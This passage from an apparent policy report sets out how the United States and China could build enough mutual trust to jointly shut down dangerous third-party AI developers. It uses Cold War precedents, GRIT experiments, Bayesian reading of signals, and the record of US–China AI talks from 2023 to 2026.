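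The Cold War record favours negotiated exchange, at least for reaching particular agreements. Bunn and Holloway find that all but one of the reciprocated measures of 1957 to 1972 were conditional. The exception was the mutual practice of leaving reconnaissance satellites alone, which began as tit-for-tat. They also believe that secret talks preceded every successful conditional measure after the Cuban missile crisis.

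GRIT had one great success, Gorbachev's troop cuts, and one clear failure, Khrushchev's. Between 1953 and 1961 Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men without requiring anything in return. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda and as something economic conditions had forced on him, and did not respond. Khrushchev had made the cuts easier to dismiss by boasting about Soviet missiles and promising to "bury" capitalism, which contradicted their message.

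This comparison probably makes negotiated exchange look more effective than it is. Leaders tend to make conditional offers when private talks have already suggested that the answer will be yes, so the strategy is used in easier cases. Its record provides little evidence of how it would work between two governments that are barely talking.

### Kennedy's initiative of June 1963

On 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy called for better relations with Moscow in a speech at American University. He announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not test there. Soviet newspapers printed the whole speech, and the Soviet Union did not jam the Voice of America's broadcast of it.

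According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech, and in about a month and a half they completed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. Over the following months, both announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons. About 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops left the two Germanies. Bunn notes that none of these later steps involved detailed negotiation or verification, although the governments consulted informally before each one.

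The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment" and treated it as a real-world trial of a strategy much like Osgood's. In his account, the initiatives worked almost too well and stalled by the autumn. Hopes of further agreements had risen higher than the administration wanted, allies such as West Germany objected, and an election year was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun to propose its own steps, and Washington risked losing control of the process because it had to either answer them or spoil the new mood.

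Etzioni may have dated the end of the cooperation too early. The Belfer Center essay points out that he missed steps taken under President Johnson. Bunn and Holloway attribute its eventual end to growing distrust, caused partly by Khrushchev's removal in October 1964 and the escalation of the Vietnam War from 1965.

It is also unclear how far Kennedy was following a plan. The Belfer Center essay says that he was familiar with Osgood's book. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later, and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Both accounts could be true, since Kennedy may not have told Bundy about the book.

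Bunn and Holloway consider the speech GRIT-like in its language but classify the test halt as conditional reciprocity, since it would last only while the Soviet Union also refrained. Moscow replied quickly, but Kennedy's team had consulted it informally before the speech, so it was not taken by surprise. Another explanation is that the missile crisis had frightened both leaders into wanting agreements anyway. The test ban was also fairly easy to accept, because each side could continue testing underground.

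The crisis and the private contacts probably explain why the Soviet Union was ready to reply. The speech may explain why the replies came so fast and in so many fields, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the crisis and the contacts. For joint policing, the safer lesson is to open a private channel before the first public step. Etzioni's account also suggests that the initiator should decide beforehand how to respond if its rival replies with a larger step than the initiator wanted.

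### Laboratory tests of GRIT

Psychologists have tested Osgood's plan, GRIT, in simple games where they can control one side's moves and compare GRIT with other strategies. Svenn Lindskold reviewed these experiments in 1978 and found that they broadly supported the plan.

In one experiment, participants could cooperate with a simulated partner or exploit it over three blocks of play. The partner followed GRIT with some participants and a control strategy with others. Some participants chose after the partner, so they could exploit its cooperation without risk. In the second block, participants cooperated more with the GRIT partner than with the control, whatever the order of play. This difference lasted through the third block, when the partner no longer retaliated against exploitation.

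Governments taking turns are in the same position. A state that replies already knows what its rival has done and can take the gain without reciprocating. The experiment suggests that people often reciprocate anyway, even once the threat of punishment is gone. But the partner was a program that followed the plan perfectly, and the participants had no allies, clients or critics at home. Yoder and Haynes's study used real opponents but paired players at random for each game, so it does not show how trust develops over a long series with the same partner.

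### A worked sequence for joint policing

The sequence below uses the earlier example of an agreement covering five developers on each side, with each government's trust in the other at 0.20. It begins with GRIT, moves to negotiated exchange and ends with tit-for-tat. Washington goes first because, as Freeman observes, the stronger party usually starts the reassurance, and in tense periods China has preferred to react to American initiatives. The size of each move is given as a fraction of the main agreement. The trust figures depend on guesses about how each type of government would behave, and the deadlines are also guesses.

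| Step | Size | Washington's trust beforehand | Expected reply | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Washington announces the plan and bans its agencies from using technology seized in raids | Near 0 | 0.20 | Private talks about possible targets | 60 days |
| 2. Washington makes an American cloud company drop a dangerous developer in a friendly country and shows Beijing the records | 0.2 | 0.20 | Beijing does the same to a developer on its side | 90 days |
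| 3. Each government cuts off two more developers on its own side at the same hour, and a third country inspects | 0.4 | 0.29 | The same act at the same time | Inspectors report within 30 days |
| 4. Each cuts off three of the five developers in the main agreement | 0.6 | 0.56 | The same | 60 days |
| 5. Each cuts off the other two | 0.4 | 0.59 | The same | 60 days |
| 6. Each cuts off one newly listed developer every quarter, with no end date | 0.2 a quarter | 0.62 | The same | End of each quarter |

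One developer is just inside the separating range for step 2 if the company's records give Beijing an even chance of exposing a bluff.

Beijing's reply to step 2 is weaker evidence than the step itself. If the step raises Beijing's trust in Washington from 0.20 to 0.33, an insincere Beijing becomes more confident that it can exploit Washington. The smallest reply that would deter it from bluffing therefore also rises from 0.20 to 0.33, but a reply that matches the step is only 0.2 in size. If a sincere Beijing would reply 80 per cent of the time and an insincere one 50 per cent, a reply should raise Washington's trust only to 0.29.

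Step 3 therefore has to be larger, and two developers on each side, worth 0.4, are enough. Both governments act at the same hour, so neither can wait to see what the other does. If a sincere Beijing would follow through 80 per cent of the time and an insincere one 25 per cent, Beijing's following through raises Washington's trust to 0.56, just above the 0.5 that the main agreement requires.

GRIT calls for a larger step after each reply, and the separating range gives a reason for this other than reducing tension. As trust rises, a state gains more from deception, so a step must be larger to rule it out. Once trust passes one half, the separating range no longer applies, and the size of each stage mainly limits how much a sincere state could lose.

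The governments should settle their responses to a poor reply before they begin, because officials who are angry or embarrassed will choose badly. For Washington, they might look like this:

| Step | No reply | Partial reply | Hostile reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go on to step 2 | Go on to step 2 | Answer the criticism once and go on to step 2 |
| 2 | Take one more step of the same size, then wait and repeat the invitation every six months | Suggest a specific developer whose closure would count, and allow 60 more days | Penalise any company that takes over the developer, and wait three months before making another offer |
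| 3 | Lift the freeze, except on developers too dangerous to release, and go back to step 2 | Keep as many developers frozen as Beijing does, and allow 30 more days | Stop joint operations for a year but continue the talks |
| 4 and 5 | Give 30 days' notice, then suspend the next stage | Match the number that Beijing has cut off | Stop sharing evidence and go back to step 3 after six months |
| 6 | Skip the next closure until Beijing catches up | Match the number that Beijing has cut off | Suspend closures for two quarters |

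China might give a partial reply to step 2 by closing a trivial customer's account. In a hostile reply, a Chinese cloud company, with official encouragement, might take on the developer that the American company had dropped. At step 3, the worst reply would be to warn the targets.

Washington stops after two unanswered steps because a third would push its total losses above its expected gain. At a trust of 0.20, it has a one-in-five chance of reaching a main agreement worth 2, so its expected gain is 0.4. It loses 0.2 on each unanswered step, so two steps already equal that gain. A strict follower of Osgood might continue anyway, which makes more sense if the steps are useful in themselves, as cutting off a genuinely dangerous developer would be.

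### How a sequence fails

A sequence can go smoothly without showing that either side is sincere. This happens when both governments reply promptly and issue warm statements, but no developer that either one values has lost anything. The next step should then include a developer that the partner would rather keep, even if that slows the sequence. Larger steps of the same easy kind would not help. Khrushchev's troop cuts were enormous, but American officials thought he would have made them anyway.

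A late reply can look like a refusal, especially if it comes from an unexpected part of the other government. In 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. In 1985 Gorbachev continued the Soviet moratorium on testing them and asked the United States to join it. The Reagan administration tested one that year instead. But in 1986 Congress cut off money for such tests against objects in space, as long as the Soviet Union also continued to refrain from testing, and American restraint lasted in some form until 1995. If Moscow had resumed testing after the American test, it would have missed a reply that was only months away.

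Beijing could receive a refusal from the White House and an offer from Congress, while Washington might hear nothing for months because several Chinese ministries were still arguing. The two governments can reduce the danger of misreading each other by agreeing that a holding answer pauses the reply deadline once, for up to 60 days. After that, Washington should treat a late reply as partial, not hostile, and judge it by its content.

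A third country's actions can also interrupt a sequence. The Soviet Union and then the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1958. France, which had made no such commitment, began testing in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, after a sharp dispute with the United States over Berlin, and used the French tests as a justification. The United States resumed soon afterwards.

In joint policing, the interruption might be a cyberattack on Chinese hospitals by a developer in a country allied with the United States, halfway through step 4. Beijing would want to know whether Washington had been protecting that developer. The process would be in trouble if either partner started citing events outside the agreement or made its next closure depend on them. The governments could agree in advance to pause the timetable for 30 days after such an event without reopening anything already shut down.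 The patron, in this case Washington, should also deal with the new offender at once rather than wait for the next scheduled closure.

After a change of government, the new leaders may have no attachment to the sequence and may have criticised it while out of power. One warning sign is that officials keep attending meetings but stop making decisions. If Washington's trust in Beijing was 0.59, and it thought a new leadership had a 20 per cent chance of turning a sincere China insincere, its trust would fall to 0.47, just below the threshold. It would then make more sense to repeat a joint trial like step 3 than to press on with step 5 or abandon the process. Neither government should schedule a large stage across an American presidential inauguration, since the date is known years ahead.

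A new government can also be a chance to restart cooperation. McGillivray and Smith (2000) study strategies that punish a particular leader instead of the whole nation and end the punishment when that leader leaves office. If Washington suspended closures because Beijing had cheated, it could offer to let a new Chinese leadership start again at step 2. That would give the successor a reason to break with the old policy. The offer would be less useful with a country whose leaders stay for decades, or where the same officials remain in charge after the leader goes.

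The hardest partner to deal with is an insincere one that behaves well until the stakes are high. Suppose Beijing is insincere and has become sure that Washington is sincere. If Beijing cheats at a step worth α, it gains 2α and the sequence ends. If it cooperates, it gains α and can cheat at the next step. So it does better to wait whenever the next step is worth more than half as much as the current one. If the steps keep growing, it will cooperate until the largest one and then cheat. Osgood's rule of answering each reply with a larger step can lead to this outcome.

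Such a partner gives few warnings because its record is good. It might press to combine several stages into one, ask for a fixed end date, or always place its most valuable client last on the list. The defence is to avoid a large final step. If the main agreement were a single round, this partner could take 2 from it and leave a sincere Washington with a loss of 1. If the agreement is split into steps 4 and 5, with nothing to follow, the partner can take at most 1.4, and Washington loses 0.4 at the moment of betrayal.

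Step 6 makes cheating even less attractive. If Beijing is insincere and cheats at step 5, it gains an extra 0.4, but the loss of later closures would cancel that gain within two quarters. This depends on the developers being roughly equal in danger and value. If one is much more dangerous or valuable than the rest, the governments should cut it off early in step 4, with inspectors present, instead of leaving it until the end.

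## Judging whether the partner's moves are sincere

Each step in such a sequence ends with one side judging what its rival's reply meant. Suppose Beijing persuades a neutral country to shut down an AI developer whose model gave useful help with making a pathogen, and that Washington's trust in Beijing was 0.20 the day before. An analyst has to decide what it should be now.

### How far trust should move

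As with joint interdictions, the answer depends on how likely a sincere government and an insincere one would each have been to act. A sincere government would probably have acted (say, a 0.8 chance), though it might have been busy or have wanted to save its influence with the host country for another time. An insincere one might have acted too (say, a 0.4 chance), since the developer was not friendly to China.

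Of 100 governments that looked the way Beijing did the day before, 20 would be sincere. Sixteen of those 20 would have closed the developer, and so would 32 of the other 80. Beijing is one of those 48, so the chance that it is sincere is 16 in 48, or 0.33.

If the developer had been valuable to China, an insincere government would rarely have closed it. At a chance of 0.05, only four of the 80 insincere governments would have done so. Sixteen of the 20 governments that closed it would then be sincere, and trust would rise to 0.80, well above the 0.5 that a sincere state needs before it enters the main agreement.

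The result depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 2 in the first case and 16 in the second. Trust of 0.20 is odds of 1 to 4, so a ratio of 4 is just enough to make the odds even.

| Trust at the start | Ratio needed to reach 0.5 | Independent moves needed, each with a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 |

Inaction is also evidence. Four of the 20 sincere governments and 48 of the 80 insincere ones leave the developer alone, so if Beijing had done the same, trust in its sincerity should have fallen to 0.08.

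Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, so the analyst should check how much the answer changes with them. If the insincere government's chance is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, trust ends up between 0.40 and 0.25, and the recommendation is still to keep going with small steps. Very low estimates need the most care, because a chance of 0.02 gives a trust level of 0.91, while 0.15 gives only 0.57.

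The laboratory game gives a rough idea of what ratios to expect. Yoder and Haynes reported what share of cooperative first moves came from sincere players. If sincere and insincere players were about equally common, those shares imply ratios of less than 1.5 at the smallest opening stakes and a little under 6 at the largest. Real governments may differ more sharply than students playing for a dollar, but an analyst who claims a ratio of 16 should be able to explain why an insincere rival would have been so reluctant to make the move.

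### Moves that share a motive

Suppose Beijing gets a second developer closed a month later, and the analyst again puts the chances at 0.8 and 0.4. If the two decisions were independent, the two ratios of 2 multiply to 4 and trust reaches 0.50.

But perhaps both developers had let Chinese users read about banned subjects. An insincere government that closed one to protect its censorship would close the other for the same reason. After the first closure, the analyst should therefore have expected the second whether or not the government was sincere. Trust stays at 0.33, and ten more closures of that sort would not change it.

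An insincere Beijing could have several motives, and different motives can lead to the same move. Suppose the analyst thinks that an insincere Beijing has a 50 per cent chance of being a shielder, 30 per cent of being a free-rider and 20 per cent of being a harvester. The chance that it would have closed the first developer is 50 per cent for a shielder, 10 per cent for a free-rider and 60 per cent for a harvester. The average, weighted by how likely each type is, is the 0.4 used above.

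Once Beijing has acted, the free-rider is a minor concern. Its share of the remaining suspicion falls from 30 per cent to 7.5, while the shielder's rises to 62.5. An insincere Beijing would now make a second closure of the same sort half the time, so another one would raise trust only to 0.44. Closing a Chinese client would be more informative. If a shielder would do that only a tenth of the time, and the other two insincere types as often as before, trust would rise to 0.55, even if a sincere government would do it only six times in ten. The next move to look for is therefore one that the most likely remaining kind of insincere partner would refuse to make.

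### Which interest drove the move

This ambiguity is the third of Yoder's barriers to reassurance. An observer is unsure both what the rival wants on an issue and how much it cares about that issue compared with others. Yoder compares the problem to an algebraic expression with more than one unknown.

His main example is China's push for control of the South China Sea. China might want the natural resources there, more regional military power, control of maritime trade, or the satisfaction of a national claim. The United States cares little about the resources or the national claim, but a great deal about military power and trade. The same patrols and island bases would serve all four goals, so Washington can learn less from them than it would like about how China will behave elsewhere.

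An insincere state can exploit the confusion by blaming its unfriendly acts on a motive its rival does not much mind. Nazi Germany did this in the 1930s when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. Soviet officials after 1945 similarly attributed their conduct in Eastern Europe to insecurity and temporary military need. Yoder argues that states are more candid when they make threats, because they want concessions on the issues they value most and so have reason to identify those issues.

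This also weakens the assumption in Kydd's work that cooperation on trade can reassure two states enough for them to cooperate on security. The assumption holds if a state is generally cooperative or generally hostile, but it may fail if the state likes trade and also wants territory. An AI analyst should be similarly wary of treating Beijing's help against online fraud as evidence that it would police its friends' military projects.

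Suppose that, besides helping with pathogens, the closed developer's model answered questions about Chinese politics, undercut Chinese AI companies on price and had many users inside China. Beijing might have acted for any of four reasons, and its next steps would differ depending on the reason.

| Beijing's motive | What Washington would probably see next | What Beijing would do about the next dangerous project |
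|---|---|---|
| Fear of the pathogen help | It asks what happened to copies of the model | Act, whatever the project's politics |
| Censorship | It lets the developer reopen once political answers are blocked | Act only if the project embarrasses the Party |
| Trade | A Chinese company takes over the customers and nobody checks its model | Act only against competitors |
| Control at home | It loses interest once Chinese users have no access | Block the project in China and ignore it elsewhere |

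Beijing would have the same difficulty with Washington. If American officials got a Gulf state to close a data centre that rented chips both to a dangerous developer and to Chinese companies, Chinese officials could not tell from the closure alone whether Washington was policing AI or tightening its chip controls.

The most useful evidence comes from cases where different motives would lead to different actions. One developer might run a dangerous model that carefully avoids Chinese politics, while another runs a harmless model that mocks Chinese leaders. If Beijing has only the second one closed, the motive was almost certainly censorship. Censorship and commercial rivalry would give an insincere government little reason to close the first, so its chance of doing so might be 0.1 instead of 0.4. In that case, closing the first should raise trust from 0.20 to 0.67.

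As with measures at home, a selfish motive makes the signal uninformative only if an insincere government would have had the same motive. Even then the closure has some practical value, since Washington can count on Beijing to deal with projects of that type, though it learns nothing about how Beijing would treat other projects.

Unfriendly moves can mislead in the same way. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered far more to Washington than to London. As those disputes were settled in America's favour, the main questions left were broader ones on which the two countries largely agreed. Yoder therefore argues that the earlier hostility had been a poor guide to their later relations. If Beijing refused to join a raid on a developer in Taiwan, the refusal would be strong evidence of its position on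 Taiwan but very weak evidence of whether it was willing to police AI.

### How real observers read signals

The arithmetic depends on the observer weighing the evidence evenly. Yoder and Haynes distinguish a signal's objective credibility, which is how much likelier a sincere state is to send it than an insincere one, from its subjective credibility, which is how much it changes the minds of the people who receive it. Several studies suggest that the two often differ.

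In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. They attribute this to motivated scepticism, in which people accept information that suits their existing outlook and find fault with the rest.

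The gap in trust between hawks and doves can widen somewhat without any bias. Suppose a hawk whose trust in Beijing is 0.05 and a dove whose trust is 0.40 both see a move with a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning a sincere partner is twice as likely to make it as an insincere one. If both update correctly, the hawk's trust rises to about 0.10 and the dove's to 0.57, so the gap grows and only the dove is ready to cooperate. The sign of bias is that the two give the same move different ratios. An office can check for that by asking each of them how likely the move would be from a sincere partner and from an insincere one, instead of asking for a verdict.

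The respondents were ordinary citizens, but officials may not do much better. In an earlier survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, listed by Kertzer, how credible the members found costly signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. Kertzer also compared elites with the public across 162 paired experimental treatments and concluded that scholars exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions.

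Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, studied how governments interpreted signals. She read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her three cases were American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter, American views of it in Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She tested whether observers attend to costly actions such as withdrawing from a foreign war, to changes in military strength, or to whatever their own or their organisation's habits make prominent. She found strong support for the third account and mixed support for the other two.

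Yarhi-Milo found that political leaders relied on their own theories and expectations and on vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders in person. They sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's military inventory, which they had spent years learning to count. Yarhi-Milo expects hawks to dismiss a costly gesture as a trick or as a move made for economic or domestic reasons. She told Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, that a leader's intuition sometimes has more effect than intelligence reports.

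Her study does not settle who was right, because she did not try to establish what the Soviet or Nazi leaders really intended. But Neville Chamberlain clearly misjudged Hitler. After meeting him in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man who could be relied upon to keep his word. Reagan also warmed to Gorbachev through their meetings, and his impression has held up much better. Leaders can learn something from meeting in person, but a wrong impression feels as convincing as a right one.

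In joint policing, these habits could lead a president to judge Beijing's sincerity by how well a dinner with its leader went, and an intelligence service to judge it by counting Chinese chips and data centres. Neither would be examining which third-party projects had closed and who had lost from the closures.

Robert Jervis, whose *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) shaped most later work on the subject, argued that people tend to see what they expect to see. Much of this is reasonable, since interpreting an ambiguous report requires some idea of who sent it and why. It becomes a problem when people interpret every new fact as support for what they already believe. An official who is sure that China protects its clients can dismiss a closure as staged and still count a refusal as evidence for that belief. Yarhi-Milo cites another of Jervis's points, that observers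 draw different conclusions from the same costly act because they disagree about what such acts usually accompany. Someone who thinks that governments facing unrest at home start quarrels abroad will take a wave of labour strikes in China as a warning, while a colleague who doubts the theory will ignore it.

Discussion in committee does little to correct misjudgments of a rival. Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes ran a large experiment on how groups judge an adversary's resolve, and found that groups started with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less in response to new information. Kertzer and other coauthors ran three more group experiments on biases that tend to make people hawkish, such as reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of an offer because an opponent made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, and diverse groups were no less biased than uniform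 ones.

Seeing things from the rival's side may not help either. When Kertzer, Brutger and Quek asked people in China and the United States to take the other country's perspective, doing so often made them favour escalation, perhaps because people who imagine an angry rival prepare for a fight.

### Guarding against both mistakes

An analyst can dismiss a real signal or believe a false one. In the one-round game the two mistakes are equally harmful, since each leaves a sincere state 1 worse off than it could have been. If enforcing alone would bring a larger loss, a state needs more trust before it acts. Lowering the estimate of trust as well would count the same danger twice.

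The best protection against dismissing a real signal is to write down, before the reply is due, how likely a sincere government would be to make the move and how likely an insincere one would be. Afterwards, almost any move can be explained cynically. If the estimates are on paper, an official who wants to dismiss a developer's closure as staged must explain why an insincere government now seems more likely to have ordered it than when the estimates were made. There can be good reasons, such as news that the developer was already bankrupt.

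Analysts can also check whether their forecasts are consistent. Their current trust must equal the average of the trust levels they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by the chance of each. Before Beijing's decision on the pathogen developer, trust was 0.20. There was a 0.48 chance that Beijing would act, which would raise trust to 0.33, and a 0.52 chance that it would not, which would lower trust to 0.08. The weighted average is 0.20, the same as the starting level. An analyst who would lower trust if Beijing did nothing but leave it unchanged if Beijing acted has made an error, whatever Beijing's real intentions.

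Because groups update too little, the estimates should come from several people working separately, including at least one known hawk and one known dove. An office could then combine their ratios before anyone meets to discuss them. This advice is an inference from the group experiments, and nobody seems to have tried the method on signals between the United States and China.

To guard against false signals, the analyst should list the motives that would explain all the friendly moves, and count moves that share a motive as one piece of evidence. Someone who did not attend the summit should score the rival's actions from the record, without knowing how warm the conversation was. The analyst should also check that the sacrifice has lasted. For example, a developer that was closed might reopen six months later under a new name in the same building. If that happens after 10% of closures by sincere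 governments and 40% of closures by insincere ones, the estimated probability that the rival is sincere should fall from 0.33 to 0.11, lower than before the closure.

Evidence the rival did not mean to reveal deserves extra attention. A private meeting in which a Chinese official scolds a cloud company is harder to stage than a press conference, although a government that knows its rival is listening can stage the meeting too.

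Washington can also remove Beijing's reason for pretending. Yoder suggests that a declining power might pull back from a region so that a rising one has less need to hide its aims there. In joint policing, Washington could stop pressing Beijing about one class of lesser projects for six months and offer nothing for closing them. If Beijing kept closing them, pressure could not be the reason. Washington should choose a class of projects it could tolerate if the closures stopped.

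### A partner that cannot deliver

Some failures to enforce have nothing to do with intentions. The host country may ignore its patron, a court may block the order, a provincial government may protect the company involved, or the officials in charge may not know how to trace rented computing power. Jervis argued that governments tend to see one another as more centralised and better coordinated than they are. A government that makes this mistake will take confusion between two ministries for a deliberate decision. Washington is especially likely to misread Beijing this way, because China's political system looks disciplined from outside. Beijing may make the same mistake about a White House that has just lost a case in federal court.

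The procedure is the same as before, except that Washington also asks how a sincere but incapable government would have failed. Suppose a sincere Beijing would have a 60 per cent chance of closing a developer that is a Chinese client, and an insincere Beijing a 10 per cent chance. If the developer is still running when the deadline passes, Washington's trust should fall from 0.20 to 0.10. Washington then learns that Beijing had suspended a loan to the host country. If 70 per cent of sincere governments that failed would have done this, but only 15 per cent of insincere ones, trust should rise to 0.34. A government that fails after taking such a step can therefore end up more trusted than before it tried.

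Several signs help to separate the two.

- An incapable partner fails about as often with strangers' projects as with its friends'. An unwilling one does well until a friend is involved.
- It reports the failure before anyone discovers it, because it has no client to cover for.
- It does the parts that lie within its power. If a Chinese ministry cannot move the host government, it can still stop a Chinese company from selling the developer more chips.
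- Its record improves when the obstacle goes, for example after a new law gives its regulator the missing authority.

Offering help is a more active test. Washington might supply the evidence that a foreign court requires, or ask its own allies to support the request. A partner that wants to act will usually accept, while one that doesn't will tend to find a new obstacle. The help should be useful only for the case at hand, because a partner that wants only the benefits of cooperation would gladly accept software for tracing chips and might then fail to act anyway.

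Free-riding is neither clearly sincere nor clearly hostile, since a government may share its rival's aims and still leave the rival to do the work. Either government can test for the difference by choosing targets that only its partner can reach. If Beijing shuts down developers that Washington could never have reached, its failure to act against the others was probably free-riding rather than hostility.

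### When to reopen a settled judgement

An analyst whose trust in the partner has reached 0.80 after two years of good conduct should still be able to lower it, and it helps to decide in advance which events will require a review. In a programme of quarterly closures, a sincere partner might miss 20% of deadlines and an insincere partner 50%. A single miss would then lower trust from 0.80 to 0.62, and a second, unrelated miss would lower it to 0.39, below the level at which cooperation is worthwhile. Two misses with the same cause, such as one long court case, should count as one, just as two closures with the same motive do.

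After some events, the analyst should reassess the partner's sincerity from scratch instead of adjusting the earlier judgment. These events include new leadership, a new ministry in charge of AI enforcement, a sudden lead in AI, and the end of whatever gave the partner a reason to keep its commitments, such as a trade deal whose benefits have all been delivered. The reassessment means reviewing the partner's earlier moves and asking how likely an insincere government would be to make them under the new conditions.

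Governments need to review their distrust as well as their trust, but they are less likely to review distrust. A government that has decided its rival is insincere stops proposing joint operations, then takes the resulting lack of cooperation as proof. If it sets the probability that its rival is sincere at exactly zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. At 0.01, a single move would have to be 99 times as likely from a sincere rival as from an insincere one to bring the odds to even.

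The government should therefore hold the review regularly, perhaps every six months, and each time make one more small offer and record its forecast of the rival's answer. If the rival accepts twice when the forecast put the chance of acceptance at one in ten, the forecast is probably wrong. The government may have misjudged the rival's intentions, or how attractive the offer would be to an insincere rival.

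## A worked case: US–China moves on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have dealt with each other over AI for three years, long enough to apply these methods to their record. Their leaders met six times between November 2023 and November 2026, and five of the meetings produced some agreement about AI. Neither government has announced a joint act against a third-party AI project, so each has to judge the other mostly by those agreements.

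Each move below gets three scores from 0 to 2. The sincerity score is 0 if an insincere state would have made the move as readily as a sincere one, and 2 if an insincere state would probably have refused. The cost score measures what the government gave up. The third-party score is 0 if the move had nothing to do with third parties, 1 if officials only talked about them, and 2 if somebody acted against one. The scores are this report's judgement, and another reader of the same record could reasonably shift several by a point. Adding a move's three scores together would mislead, because a high cost score cannot make up for a 0 on sincerity.

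### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Relations had been poor since February, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and both leaders wanted a calmer year. The agreement was not evidence of sincerity, because an insincere government would have agreed to talk just as readily.

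At Woodside, the two governments also reached an agreement about policing third parties, but it concerned drugs. China promised to act against private companies selling the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and the United States lifted its trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute. Each government gave something up, but an insincere China might have done the same to get the restrictions lifted, so the signal was only moderately strong. The agreement was still closer to joint policing than anything the two governments have done about AI.

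The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the American account, the two sides discussed their approaches to AI risk, and the Americans raised concerns about misuse, including by China. According to the Chinese account, the delegation objected to American restrictions and pressure on China's AI sector. The Chinese side reportedly spent much of the discussion on export controls. An insincere state seeking concessions might do that, but so might a sincere one whose companies could not buy the chips they needed. This focus shows only that Beijing ranked chips above the risks Washington had come to discuss. No second round followed before Biden left office.

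At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. China's official summary echoed that wording, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. This is the only agreement in the record that both governments put in writing in matching terms and that names something neither would let AI do.

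Washington gave up nothing in Lima, because it had announced the same policy in its 2022 nuclear review. Beijing's agreement was slightly more informative. Washington had been pressing Beijing for months to drop its resistance to nuclear arms talks, and in September Beijing had declined to endorse guidelines on military AI that about 60 countries accepted in Seoul. But neither country was planning to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, as Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, acknowledged to reporters in Lima. He valued the statement as a foundation for later work on nuclear risk and AI safety, but it was not clear at the time whether any would follow.

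### The 2026 summits in Beijing and Washington

The next step came 18 months later, under a new American president. Donald Trump paid a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said on 19 May that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments.

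The two governments described the rest of the summit differently. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their published summaries and found "a mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington advertising deals and Beijing advertising a doctrine. Both used the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) put the phrase at the top of a list of practical gains. The difference could matter for joint policing. If Beijing takes strategic stability to mean that neither side should try to hold the other back, it may see each new chip control as a breach of the relationship, while Washington sees an ordinary trade measure.

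Chinese specialists were fairly hopeful. Fudan University (2026) published an analysis arguing that the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework and that long-term prospects for cooperation remained promising.

The first session of the new dialogue took place in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. It was held during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who also lead the trade talks, headed the delegations. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, adds that the two sides agreed to set up a channel for major AI emergencies and to meet again before the end of the year.

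Handling AI within the trade talks puts it in front of senior officials who meet often. It also exposes AI cooperation to any dispute over tariffs, the same danger that the North Korean sanctions raised.

Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement at the White House on 24 September. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It said the dialogue would be used to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. China's foreign ministry used nearly the same words, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but called the subject AI throughout. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

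The two governments had two differences that matter more than the name. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account, Xi told Trump the two sides could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. The quoted passages of the American fact sheet mention only risks, benefits and incidents. The two governments also disagree about where their dialogue fits. Four days after the summit, Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and presented the talks with Washington as one path among several, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has taken almost the opposite view. "We don't work for the global order," he told reporters in November, as quoted in IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

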